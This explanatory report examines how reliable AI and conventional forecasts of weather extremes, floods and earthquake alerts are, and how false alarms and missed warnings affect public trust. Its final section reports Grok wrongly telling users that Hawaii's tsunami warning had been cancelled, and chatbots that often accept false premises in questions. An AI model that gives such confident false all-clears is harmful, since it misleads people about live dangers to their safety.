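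HRES computes one possible future in full rather than averaging in this way, so it may forecast a record that never happens or fail to forecast a real one.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average will fall further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes. This weakens the argument that AI models have a built-in ceiling, because errors that grow with the size of the record do not prove that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

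An ensemble avoids the problem by keeping the possibilities separate. About a fifth of its forecasts for Thursday would show 44°C, and a city willing to open cooling centres on a one-in-five chance of such heat could act on that. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to forecast record-breaking events poorly too, because they are trained on the same historical data, but had not tested any. According to Physics World, the team is now testing them.

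### What happened when researchers tested ensembles

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The study covered only heat over land in 2022, with forecasts up to five days ahead. One of its measures, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Always forecasting a record with certainty would score a perfect 0 when a record was broken but the worst possible score, 1, at all other times, so the measure does not reward false alarms.

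In forecasts of heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Weather services usually correct the known biases of their physics-based forecasts, and a simple correction of this kind improved the ensemble's score by 14%, which narrowed the AI models' lead but did not close it.

Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, depending on the lead time. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2. In the July 2022 heatwave, all the physics-based forecasts for London made 12 and 36 hours ahead were too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the actual one. The percentages cover only records that were broken, which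 can make a model that predicts extreme heat too often look better than it is, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested cold and wind as well as heat. They compared four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) with the same physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Their main score covers both the probability of a record and its size, and penalises false alarms. The table shows how much better or worse the AI ensembles scored on records than the physics-based one.

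| | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat, all four models** | 18% to 34% better | 2% to 10% better |
| **Cold, all four models** | 34% to 41% better | 9% to 17% better |
| **Wind, three larger models** | 16% to 19% better | still better |
| **Wind, small GenCast** | 29% worse | still worse |

For heat, the AI models' lead over the physics-based ensemble grew as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record, whereas a built-in ceiling on the AI forecasts would have made it shrink. The lead did shrink for wind, and in forecasts made ten days ahead of winds well beyond the old record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 scored about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better. The most extreme heat results are based on 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

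A better score did not always mean better forecasts of the records themselves. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from times when no record fell. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record did fall. Fewer false alarms save money, but they will not help anyone whom the older forecast would have failed to warn. For the most extreme cold, however, the improvement came from the events themselves, and WeatherNext 2's average error score on them was about half the physics-based ensemble's.

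Results also depend on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,268 appear in both. Many of the others occurred around the same time in nearby places. They mainly used the operational analyses, which Google had used to fine-tune its models. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their lead and fell behind on some measures.

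Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offered a more independent check. Against them, WeatherNext 2 scored 10% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, a smaller lead than against ECMWF's analyses. Both studies cover a single year, and many of the records they count were harmless, since an unusually mild January night can break a record for the month.

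### Missed records and false alarms

In the remaining October paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single forecasts from HRES with those from three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora. They tested forecasts of heat, cold and wind records in 2022, made one to ten days ahead. HRES generally scored best when they counted only the records that were broken. When they used a score that penalises a false alarm about three times as heavily as a comparable miss, the AI models did better at longer lead times.

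Their counts of misses and false alarms are more useful to someone deciding whether to act. The table gives them per 100 records broken.

| | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat records forecast** | 53 | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| **False alarms for heat** | 99 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| **Cold records forecast** | 51 | 30 | 35 | 6 |
| **False alarms for cold** | 43 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
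| **Wind records forecast** | 38 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| **False alarms for wind** | 62 | 19 | 6 | 14 |

The physics-based model's errors were more often false alarms, especially for heat, while the AI models' errors were mostly misses. All the models did worst on wind, and the AI models missed at least nine in ten wind records.

Suppose a household takes precautions whenever a model forecasts record heat. Over 100 heat records, a household following HRES would act 152 times and be caught unprepared 47 times. A household following Aurora would act 38 times and be caught unprepared 73 times. Following HRES therefore means acting 114 more times to avoid being unprepared 26 times, so it is the better guide if being unprepared is more than about four times as bad as taking precautions. That is easily true when the precautions are closing the blinds and checking on an elderly neighbour, but a factory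 that must halt production might prefer Aurora.

A forecaster can change the balance between false alarms and misses without changing the model. If an AI model makes extremes too mild, a weather service could issue a warning whenever the forecast comes within two degrees of a record, which would mean fewer misses but more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same amount of information about which days would be extreme, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat behind. The models differed mainly in how often they forecast a record.

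An earlier paper by some of the same statisticians, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found that after a statistical correction, GraphCast and FuXi were usually more informative about extremes than HRES. But the paper fitted the correction to the same forecasts it scored, and Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that a weather service might not do as well on future records.

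Members of the public usually cannot make this correction themselves. Someone who checks a weather app sees a single high temperature for Thursday and does not know whether it is one possible outcome or an average of many. If it is an average, a forecast of 38°C could mean that 38°C is almost certain or that there is a fair chance of 44°C. A probability of dangerous heat would be more useful than a more precise temperature.

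### Storms that came out too weak

By flattening peaks, AI forecasts can understate the danger a hurricane poses to people. ECMWF's AIFS, a European AI model, predicted tracks well in 2025 but strength badly. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that its wind speeds that year were almost 29 knots too low on average. With an error of that size, a Category 3 hurricane with winds of 100 knots would be forecast as a Category 1.

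Maier-Gerber and colleagues blame the coarse grid, which cannot fully represent the storm's core, and training that favours a single smooth forecast. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FuXi-TC*, point to the reanalysis data used for training, which make cyclones too weak. Even a model that copied these data perfectly would underestimate the storm's strength. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from an archive of individual storms, which probably helps explain why it does better on an equally coarse grid.

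In August 2026, ECMWF announced a way to correct the AIFS's storm wind speeds without changing the AIFS itself. A second machine-learning system uses the forecast storm and its surroundings to estimate the likely error in wind speed. It was trained on storms from 2016 to 2024. On storms from 2025, it reduced the average bias from almost 29 knots to about 2, and the typical error to around 11 knots, level with Google's model.

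The correction helped most with *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, leaving people little time to prepare. The error in those cases fell from about 70 knots to 23, which is still enough to put a storm in the wrong category. Every system that Maier-Gerber and colleagues compared underestimated the peak of some of these storms.

ECMWF had not yet added the correction to its real-time forecasts when it announced the results, and the tested version covers only the single AIFS forecast. Local 10 therefore advised readers in September to be wary of forecasts of weak storms from the European AI ensembles for the rest of the 2026 season.

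### Rain and floods

None of the studies of record-breaking weather tested rain forecasts, although floods are among the deadliest extreme weather events. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Rain also falls in small, fast-changing patches, and Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) acknowledges that AI forecasts often blur rain or miss the edges of severe storms.

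WeatherNext 3, which Google released in September 2026, learns from satellite and weather-station observations as well as conventional analyses, and makes a new forecast every hour. Google reports that its early rain forecasts score up to 60% better than the forecasts it compared them with when checked against a NASA satellite dataset that was also used in training. Against rain gauges, the improvement was 10%, which is the better guide for someone who lives beside a stream.

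The model now supplies forecasts to Google Search, Maps and the Gemini chatbot, so many people will rely on it without choosing to. Its technical paper, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), describes the model as experimental and tells users to always defer to official alerts, but few people who look up tomorrow's rain will read that warning.

River floods are easier to predict than rain, because water takes hours or days to move downstream. But many rivers, especially in poorer countries, have no gauge to measure the flow, so engineers cannot fit a model to them individually. Google instead trains one neural network on many rivers at once. The network takes in recent and forecast weather, along with facts about the land such as its slope and soil, and learns how different kinds of catchment turn rain into river flow. It can then forecast the flow of a river it has no measurements from.

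Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested an AI model on extreme floods in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, using records from 5,680 gauges. To simulate rivers without gauges, they withheld some records from training and compared the model's forecasts with those measurements. Forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the leading global system, Europe's GloFAS. The model was also about as accurate for floods that occur once in five years as GloFAS was for those that occur every year.

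Five extra days is a large gain for villages like those in Bihar that receive Google's alerts, but it is measured against a system that struggles on the same rivers, so it does not show that most forecasts of severe floods are right. Rivers can also flood far more severely than they do once in five years. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) studied rarer floods on US rivers in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They removed the largest floods from a similar network's training data, and it still predicted them well compared with two conventional models. Adding a rule that water cannot appear or vanish made its forecasts of extremes worse, although such physical knowledge might be expected to help.

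These results apply to rivers that rise over days. A model that predicts one flow per day is no help against a flash flood like the one in Kerr County.

### When conditions change

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the number of flu cases in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The estimates closely matched past official figures and came out a week or two sooner. But they badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring, outside the usual season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that a revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point its estimate was more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

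The link between searches and illness had changed because healthy people searched for flu when it was in the news, and Google's changes to its search engine altered what people typed. Later systems use searches alongside the latest official case counts and update the relationship every week. Since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has also collected flu forecasts from many research teams, and it now combines them into an ensemble. COVID-19 forecasts were combined in the same way. The combined forecasts were more dependable than most individual ones but still did poorly when cases began to rise or fall quickly.

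Weather models have an advantage over Flu Trends because they start from fresh observations every few hours and forecasters can check their predictions the next day. Forecasters would soon notice a general decline in accuracy, but a decline limited to extremes could go unnoticed for years because there are few extremes to check. Zhang and colleagues note that AI models tend to do worse the further they get from the years they were trained on. The version of WeatherNext 2 that did well in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test on 2022 was trained on data up to the end of 2021, so the test covered only the first year after its training data.

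## What false alarms and missed warnings do to later reliance

Every forecast model raises some false alarms and misses some disasters, and people who have lived through those errors may treat the next warning differently. A false alarm can cause a needless evacuation, and it may also make people less likely to act on the next true warning, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. There is unusually extensive evidence about this effect from earthquake alerts, because computers send them to millions of phones at once, and Google then asks the owners what they did and whether they would trust the next one.

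### How earthquake alerts work

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. *P-waves* travel through rock at roughly six kilometres a second and seldom do much damage. *S-waves* travel at about three and a half kilometres a second and shake the ground harder. Sensors near where the earthquake starts can pick up the P-waves and trigger an alert over the internet. The alert can overtake both kinds of wave, so phones further away can sound before the strong shaking reaches them.

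Suppose a system sends an alert five seconds after an earthquake starts. The S-waves take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away, so people there get about 24 seconds of warning. In a town 15 kilometres away, the shaking starts after about four seconds, before the alert arrives. The people closest to the earthquake usually face the strongest shaking and get the least warning.

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, relies on purpose-built seismometers. In most other places, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses Android phones as detectors. The sensor that rotates a phone's screen when it is turned sideways can also detect an earthquake's P-wave (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). A phone that is plugged in and lying still sends Google a signal and its rough location, and Google's servers check whether the signals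 from many phones fit an earthquake. By the end of 2023, the system covered 98 countries, many of them without a warning network.

Google sends two kinds of earthquake alert. "Be Aware" alerts, for weak shaking, look like ordinary notifications and make no sound on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. "Take Action" alerts, for moderate or stronger shaking, fill the screen and make a loud noise whatever the phone's settings. The software estimates the earthquake's magnitude to determine who gets which alert, but the first few seconds of an earthquake provide little data. Waiting would improve the estimate but use up warning time.

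An earthquake warning system would make errors even with perfect information about the earthquake. In simulations by Minson and colleagues, the system was given every earthquake's final size and position the moment it began, but the shaking at any one spot still differed from the prediction by about a factor of two. Sending alerts at a 10% chance of damage instead of 50% raised the share of damaging earthquakes it caught from 28% to 73%, and the share of alerts that were false from 31% to 70%. The lower threshold is a bad choice if false alarms teach people to ignore the system.

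Seismologists don't have time to weed out false alerts. In the Marmara earthquake of April 2025, Istanbul got only about five seconds of warning.

### An alert for an earthquake that never happened

At 8:06 am on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, with instructions to drop, cover and hold on. No such earthquake had occurred. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away (Fang, 2025). At least one television station, KTVU, reported the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. People who turned on the television to check the alert, as many do, could have seen that report and taken it as confirmation.

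Fang reported that the USGS cancelled the alert after several minutes and deleted the earthquake from its website. The agency's statement on X, which SFist (2025) quoted, came at 8:45, 39 minutes after the alert.

USGS first said that at least four stations had detected ground motion. Its fuller explanation in January, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), describes how unrelated problems led the software to misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one had malfunctioned, and one, in a town, had picked up local noise. The system's safeguards against such signals were not enough. USGS is changing how the software recognises false triggers, and has to do so without slowing down real alerts.

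People who received the alert had no easy way to tell that it was false. In December 2024, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake had struck about 39 miles east of Carson City. According to ShakeAlert, the system sent its first message 16.3 seconds after that earthquake began and estimated its magnitude correctly.

Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the system's first completely false alert, although it had sometimes alerted too wide an area. The team behind MyShake, an app that passes on the alerts, counted more than 170 real ones since 2019. That is a good record, but five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to the agency that the false alert had confused emergency managers as well as the public, and asked what checks it makes before sending alerts.

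There is no good evidence yet on whether people who received the false alert took the next one less seriously. A chance to find out came in June 2026, when phones across northern Nevada received an alert for a real earthquake in California more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). Anyone who felt nothing might have counted it as another false alarm. The false alert does not seem to have deterred the state's seismologists, who are working with the USGS on a plan to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada.

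### The missed warning in Türkiye

Google's system made a far more serious error on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 4:17 am. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. Ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but Google sent only 469 of these alerts. About half a million people received a Be Aware alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

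The system underestimated another large earthquake later that day and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and almost four million Be Aware alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them a timely alert would have saved, since many were asleep in buildings that collapsed.

Google's researchers then changed the software and simulated the first earthquake again. The system produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different earthquake, because the researchers had changed the software in response to this one.

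Missed warnings are much easier to overlook than false alarms, because people who receive no alert may not know that the system should have sent one. BBC reporters spent months looking for someone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake and found nobody. Google did not publish the figures until 2025, so for two years Android users had little reason to trust the system less, and some may have kept assuming that their phones would wake them in time.

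### The Marmara earthquake

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, about 75 kilometres from Istanbul. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that Google's system detected it after 5.31 seconds and sent alerts to more than 16 million users. Phones along the coast detected it before the official seismic stations did.

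Google's earlier accounts give different figures. Stogaitis put the first alert at 8.0 seconds after the earthquake began and the number of alerts at over 11 million. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) puts the first alert at about 7 seconds. Mousavi and colleagues list each successive magnitude estimate with its time, so their figures are the best. The earthquake's start time is an estimate, which may explain part of the difference in seconds, and the 11 million may be an early count.

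Mousavi and colleagues report that the system's Be Aware alerts had a 90% success rate and 99% *precision*, meaning that almost everyone in the alerted areas was somewhere that shook. The results for the other kind of alert were very different.

| | Be Aware | Take Action |
|---|---|---|
| **People in the area that should have had an alert** | about 40 million | about 8 million |
| **Alert in time** | 90% | almost none |
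| **Alert too late** | about 1% | about 1% |
| **No alert of this kind** | 9% | 99% |

The software's magnitude estimate peaked at just over 6.0, which was close to the true value but low enough to make the Take Action zone far too small, and much of that zone was at sea. Most people in the more strongly shaken area did get a Be Aware alert, which is the weaker kind. The table is compatible with Stogaitis's statement that people there had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. The earthquake struck at 12:49 pm, when people were awake to notice the alerts. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night these alerts would mostly have failed to wake anyone, as in 2023.

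The percentages also count people by where they live, regardless of which alerts they received. The area with timely Be Aware alerts had about 36 million residents, but Google alerted only about 16 million phones across the whole region.

After the earthquake, 67,056 users answered a short survey attached to the alert. About half said the alert had arrived before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% afterwards. In response to a question about what they had done, 21% of responses were that they had dropped, covered and held on, and 25% that they had shared the alert. Another 36% described passive responses, such as waiting or looking for information, and 18% were that they had done nothing. Mousavi and colleagues count the first two categories as "active", for a total of 46%. Sharing an alert can protect somebody else, but only about a fifth of the responses described people protecting themselves.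 Some of those people may have been reacting to the shaking rather than the alert, since stronger shaking was associated with more action.

Istanbul had at least 359 injuries, most of which initial reports attributed to panic. In a city of nearly 16 million people, that number is consistent with the older finding that panic is rare. The survey cannot show whether the alerts made panic more or less common.

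### What Android users say about errors

Google's much larger survey of the same kind received 1,555,006 responses between February 2023 and April 2024, according to *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025). Stogaitis says 85% of respondents found the alert very helpful. Among those who had felt no shaking, 79% still found it very helpful. That share should have been far lower if false alarms quickly destroyed trust.

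However, the respondents chose to answer, so they may not be typical. The system delivered about 18 million alerts a month, and Google received roughly one response for every 170 alerts. Someone who finds the alerts a nuisance is more likely to swipe them away or turn them off than to fill in a form. The share of users who turn off alerts after receiving one and feeling no shaking would be better evidence, because it measures reliance and includes people who ignore surveys.

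People who received an alert but felt nothing had rarely received a false alarm in the strict sense. Ars Technica's article *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reported that only three of about 1,300 events that triggered alerts were false. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and many phones vibrating at once caused the third. In nearly all the other cases, people who felt nothing could look up the earthquake and see that the alert had been right. People could react worse to an alert like the one in Nevada.

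Late alerts seem to damage trust more than alerts for shaking that people don't feel. In the Marmara survey, people who received the alert after the shaking were much more likely to say they would trust the next one less. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), Mousavi and colleagues found a link of 0.21 between an alert's timing and future trust, but only 0.04 between feeling the shaking and future trust. People who had felt nothing were somewhat more likely than others to lose trust, but 1,022 of them said the experience made no difference, while 398 said they would trust the alerts less.

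Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 511 posts on X about the Marmara alerts, which they sorted with Google's Gemini model. People tended to call a late alert inaccurate, even if it described the earthquake correctly. Only 35 posts were negative. In four, people complained that the warning was too short, and the rest came from people who had expected an alert and received none. The sample is small, and most of the researchers work for Google, but the posts suggest that missed warnings reduce trust among people who know they should have received one.

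The timing of an alert only partly explains whether people come to trust the system more. Among the countries that Mousavi and colleagues compared, US users were the most likely to get their alerts before the shaking but the least likely to say they would trust the system more afterwards. They may expect more of a warning, or they may have started with more trust, which left less room for it to rise.

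### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from US tornado warnings. The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the share of warnings that were false, called the *false-alarm ratio*, at 74% over five years.

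In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes in areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

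These are large effects, and deaths are a more serious measure than answers to a survey. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. Tornadoes could be deadlier in areas with many false alarms for some other reason, such as weaker housing, that the analysis did not fully account for.

Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how often people thought the warnings were false. The weather service does not tell the public when a warning proves false, and respondents defined false alarms very differently. A family that spends an hour in the basement while a tornado passes ten miles away may consider the warning false, while the service counts it as a hit.

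It is hard to see how a local false-alarm ratio could change what people do if they do not know it. They may pick up a general doubt about warnings from neighbours and local broadcasters, or something else about those counties may partly explain the link. Surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, published by Lim, Liu and Egnoto in 2019, point to the second explanation. According to the magazine Nautilus, people were very bad at estimating how often warnings were false, and those in areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. Such areas may also have more tornadoes, which would give residents more practice and more reason to be careful.

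Older studies of other hazards mostly found no cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues cite research on hurricanes and floods in which false alarms made little difference to what people did next. Hurricanes may be a special case, because people can watch on television as one turns away and understand why the warning was reasonable.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In LeClerc and Joslyn's 2015 experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants repeatedly decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computerised aid. They trusted and followed the advice less when it had produced many false alarms. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but giving participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions. The cry-wolf effect was modest,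 and removing it would take a large reduction in false alarms.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) compared the effects of false alarms and missed events in an online experiment, described in Nautilus, in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. People whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people bought more protection, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts of a safe season. Missed events had this effect at least when protection was cheap and people could buy it in advance.

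False alarms and missed warnings are hard to reduce together. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, is convinced that false alarms killed people in the tornadoes of 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the trade-off forecasters have faced since then. Simmons and Sutter estimate that the lives saved by longer warnings roughly equal the lives lost to extra false alarms, which suggests that forecasters have little to gain in either direction.

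### Mistaken alerts in Hawaii, Los Angeles and Carnation

False tornado warnings are routine in Alabama, but some false alarms are so frightening or widespread that people remember them for years. Three American cases show how differently people can react.

At 8:08 am on 13 January 2018, phones in Hawaii displayed an alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A state employee had sent it by mistake, and the correction took 38 minutes. Sarah DeYoung and colleagues surveyed people about what they did in the meantime, according to Nautilus. Neighbours talked in their driveways, and many people rang relatives to say goodbye or searched for more information. Some noticed that the air-raid sirens were silent and suspected an error. A few walked to the beach to drink wine. People who went online tended to be reassured sooner, because a member of Congress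 had posted that the alert was false.

Checking helped people in this case, but if the missile had been real, checking would have used up the few minutes they had to find shelter. Afterwards, at least one respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

On 9 January 2025, two days into the Eaton Fire, Los Angeles County tried to warn people near a new blaze, the Kenneth Fire, to prepare to evacuate, but the message went to phones across the county, which has about 10 million residents. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving mistaken alerts into the next day. Many residents were frightened and then angry, and some said they were turning alerts off. Kevin McGowan, who ran the county's emergency management office, pleaded with them not to.

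Turning alerts off does more lasting harm than doubting them, because people who doubt an alert still receive it and can change their minds if they see smoke outside. Frequent alerts about other matters can also lead people to turn them off. US authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first decade, and Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that one agency's alerts can affect how people respond to another's. Someone who silences their phone after too many missing-person alerts could miss a tornado warning.

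Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, lies below a dam. In July 2020, a maintenance crew accidentally set off the warning sirens and a recorded message that the dam had failed. Cars filled the roads out of town, and one resident, Collienne Becker, gave up on the traffic and went home expecting to die. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site each time, but hardly anyone else came. Becker told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knows that waiting is probably wrong.

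The evidence from Carnation is only one mayor's impressions, but the town had a series of alarms that were all false, unlike the places in most studies. The cry-wolf effect may be strongest when people have never seen an alarm prove true. About three in four tornado warnings are false, but people in tornado country regularly see that some are true.

### When a worse record should change a decision

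A person who trusts a warning system less after false alarms is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a man has received ten alerts, eight of which were true. If he judges the system only by its record, he gives the next alert an 80% chance of being true. Three false alarms follow. The record is now 8 true alerts out of 13, and his estimate falls from 0.80 to

8 / 13 ≈ 0.62

Getting under a table takes almost no effort. Under the cost-loss rule, at Minson and colleagues' illustrative prices, it is worth doing if the chance of injury is above 0.01%. Suppose only one true earthquake alert in 100 would lead to an injury that taking cover could prevent. Even after the three false alarms, his chance of injury at the next alert is about 0.6%, or 60 times the threshold, so he should take cover as quickly as before.

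The better choice can be different for a shopkeeper with the same record of flood alerts. Suppose closing the shop and moving the stock costs 7,000 dollars, and a real flood would destroy 10,000 dollars' worth of stock. Moving the stock pays only if the alert is at least 70% likely to be true. If the probability is 80%, staying open costs 8,000 dollars on average, so the shopkeeper should move the stock. If it is 62%, staying open costs about 6,200 dollars on average and is the better choice.

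Most households have a lower threshold. The family that would pay $1,000 to leave and could lose $50,000 by staying should leave if the chance of that loss is above 2%. Even if they would lose their property in only one true alert in 20, the chance of losing it is 4% before the three false alarms and about 3% after them. Staying home would become the cheaper choice only after eleven false alarms in a row, so people who stop responding after two or three are usually stopping too early.

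A simple count of true and false alerts can also mislead. After the Nevada error, ShakeAlert's record was more than 170 true alerts to one false one, or over 99% true. But a resident who had received only two true alerts before the false one would put the figure at two in three. In Carnation, none of the eight alarms was true, but the chance that the next one will be true is not zero, because dams do sometimes fail. A record also becomes out of date when engineers repair the fault behind an error, as the USGS is trying to do, though the public has to trust that the repair worked until more alerts have gone out.

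A missed warning should make the man less confident that he is safe when his phone is silent. It doesn't change his 8 out of 13, which is the chance that an alert is true. Someone in Türkiye who knows about the 469 alerts has good reason to take cover at the first tremor without waiting for the phone, and no less reason to obey a Take Action alert if one arrives.

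## Whether chatbots can be trusted with emergency advice

Some people now ask a chatbot when they want to check a warning or wonder why they haven't received one. The chatbot answers in seconds, even when phone lines are jammed. It runs on a *large language model*, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words. Most chatbots can also search the web. Some emergency officials use chatbots to write public messages.

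### The tsunami warning of July 2025

On 29 July 2025, Hawaii time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 pm. That evening Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users who tag it on X, incorrectly wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm because data showed no significant waves, and that "Hawaii is safe." At 3:23 pm the waves had not yet reached the islands. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, the center kept the warning in force until after 10:30 pm, then downgraded it to an advisory.

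Four minutes after one such post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were in force for Hawaii and parts of Alaska, so neighbours asking minutes apart could have received opposite answers.

Users also complained about the AI summaries that Google often places above its search results. The evidence against Google is weaker because it consists of users' reports, and one critic had deliberately triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to a search. Google replied that its search results update quickly as new information appears and that it was now showing a dedicated tsunami alert.

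The tsunami did no major damage, so these errors probably hurt few people, if any. But a false all-clear is especially dangerous because it can send evacuees back to the beach. Going online helped people during Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, but it could have misled them in 2025. Social media was no more reliable, since AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views that evening, as Beaty (2025) describes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*.

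### Why chatbots get live warnings wrong

X did not respond to a reporter's questions about Grok's mistake, so its exact cause is unclear, but chatbots generally handle live events poorly. A model's training ends before the emergency begins, so the chatbot has to search the web, choose a few pages and write an answer from them. A tsunami bulletin applies only to particular places and only until the next bulletin replaces it. A page headed "tsunami warning cancelled" may be about another coast or an earthquake two years ago. If the chatbot doesn't check the place and the time of issue, it can combine that page with today's news in a single sentence. State of the Planet, a Columbia University publication, also cites outdated or non-local data as a cause of errors, and notes that chatbots depend on users knowing what to ask.

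*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 answered about 95% correctly, GPT-5 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. The best earlier systems had managed 70% to 80% on comparable tests. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or missed the right one. When it found the right page, it almost always read it correctly.

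Those scores are close to a best case, because BBC articles are easy to find on the web and the questions offered five possible answers. Even the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. People in an emergency also get details wrong when they ask questions. For example, someone who has heard a false rumour might ask "Why did they cancel the tsunami warning?" When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

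All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. People who ask for emergency advice in Hindi could therefore get worse answers than people who ask in the other languages.

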